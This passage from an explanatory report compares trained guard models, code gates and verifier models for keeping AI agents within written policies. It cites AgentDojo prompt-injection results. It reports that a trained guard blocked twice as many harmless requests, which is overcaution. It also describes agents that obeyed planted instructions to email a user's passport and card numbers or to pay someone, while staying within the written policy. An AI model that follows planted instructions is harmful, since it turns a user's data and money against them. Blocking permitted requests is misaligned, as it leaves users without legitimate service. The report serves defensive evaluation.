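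Training made the guard more accurate but also stricter. It let through fewer than half as many forbidden calls as before, but blocked twice as many harmless requests. Training brought the guard, a fairly small open-weight model, to about the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model that had no special training. Haiku let through 2.25 percentage points more of the forbidden calls and blocked 2.25 points fewer of the harmless requests. In a pilot with 180 cases from a different kind of simulation, training cut the share of forbidden calls the guard missed from 20.0 to 2.2 per cent, but the guard blocked about 13 points more of the harmless ones.

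Shang and colleagues tested their guard only on cases that a program could also decide, given the record of what the call did. They acknowledge that an operator can use complete code checks directly where they exist, and they didn't compare their guard with such checks. The study therefore gives the airline no reason to prefer a trained guard for its fare rule, which takes a few lines of code. A guard is more useful for written rules that nobody has turned into code. Their guard, like PolicyGuard-4B, reads the policy as part of its input, but they tested it on the same ten kinds of rule it was trained on, so a new kind might still require more training.

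### A trained defence and a gate on the same benchmark

*NOMOS* tested Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, as did Chen and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison between training the model and using a gate. By the benchmark's own scoring, attacks succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time against the trained model and in 21 of 945 cases (2.2 per cent) against the ordinary model with a gate.

In 19 of those 21 cases, no malicious call ran. Eleven were attempts that the gate blocked but the benchmark counted anyway, and two were conversations that exceeded the model's context window. In the other six, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend something in its reply, which a gate can't prevent. The remaining two of the 21 were successful attacks that involved a tool call.

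We still can't conclude that the gate is stronger, because the attacks had such different success rates to begin with. Without any defence, they succeeded between 13.6 and 60.7 per cent of the time in the four parts of the *NOMOS* test, compared with 14.7 per cent overall for Chen and colleagues' original model. Chen and colleagues repeated the user's request after each tool result, with both the original and the trained model, which is a mild defence. In *NOMOS*, repeating the request reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma 4 in the simulated bank from 46.5 to 31.9 per cent.

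In one case, the gate let the agent email a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, because the policy only forbade sending them to addresses the user hadn't mentioned. In 11 of 140 cases at the bank, the agent followed a planted instruction to pay someone the customer had paid before, which the policy also allowed. Each call looked acceptable, but the agent made it for the wrong reason. Training a model to ignore planted instructions addresses that reason directly, so it could prevent some attacks that satisfy every written rule.

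### Which method suits which rule

The airline's fare rule suits a gate. For a rule against promising changes that it doesn't allow, the airline has to rely on its prompt, on training, or on a separate check of the text. If it wants the assistant to treat bereaved customers tactfully, it can hardly list the cases in advance, and training on good examples is probably the best option. The main methods compare as follows:

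| Method | What it covers | How strongly it holds | What a rule change requires | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Text and actions, including some unforeseen cases | Lowers the chance of a breach, but can weaken other behaviour | New examples, a training run and full retesting | The weights, or the provider's fine-tuning service |
| Model editing | Text, with little evidence so far on tool calls | Often strong on the edited prompt, less reliable on rewordings and when edits accumulate | A new edit, usually quick, and tests of all the edits together | The weights, except for methods that use a memory or the prompt |
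| Consulted check | Whatever the checking tool can judge, in text or actions | Depends on the model calling the tool and accepting its verdict | An update to the checking tool | The model's prompt and list of tools |
| Code gate | Tool calls that a program can judge from reliable data | Stops every breach that its rules describe, if no route goes around it | A change to the code, or a new compilation, and tests | The software between the model and its tools |
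| Verifier model | Tool calls, including those that depend on the conversation | Stops many breaches, but can share the agent's mistakes | New policy text, and sometimes a new checklist or more training | The software between the model and its tools, and a second model |
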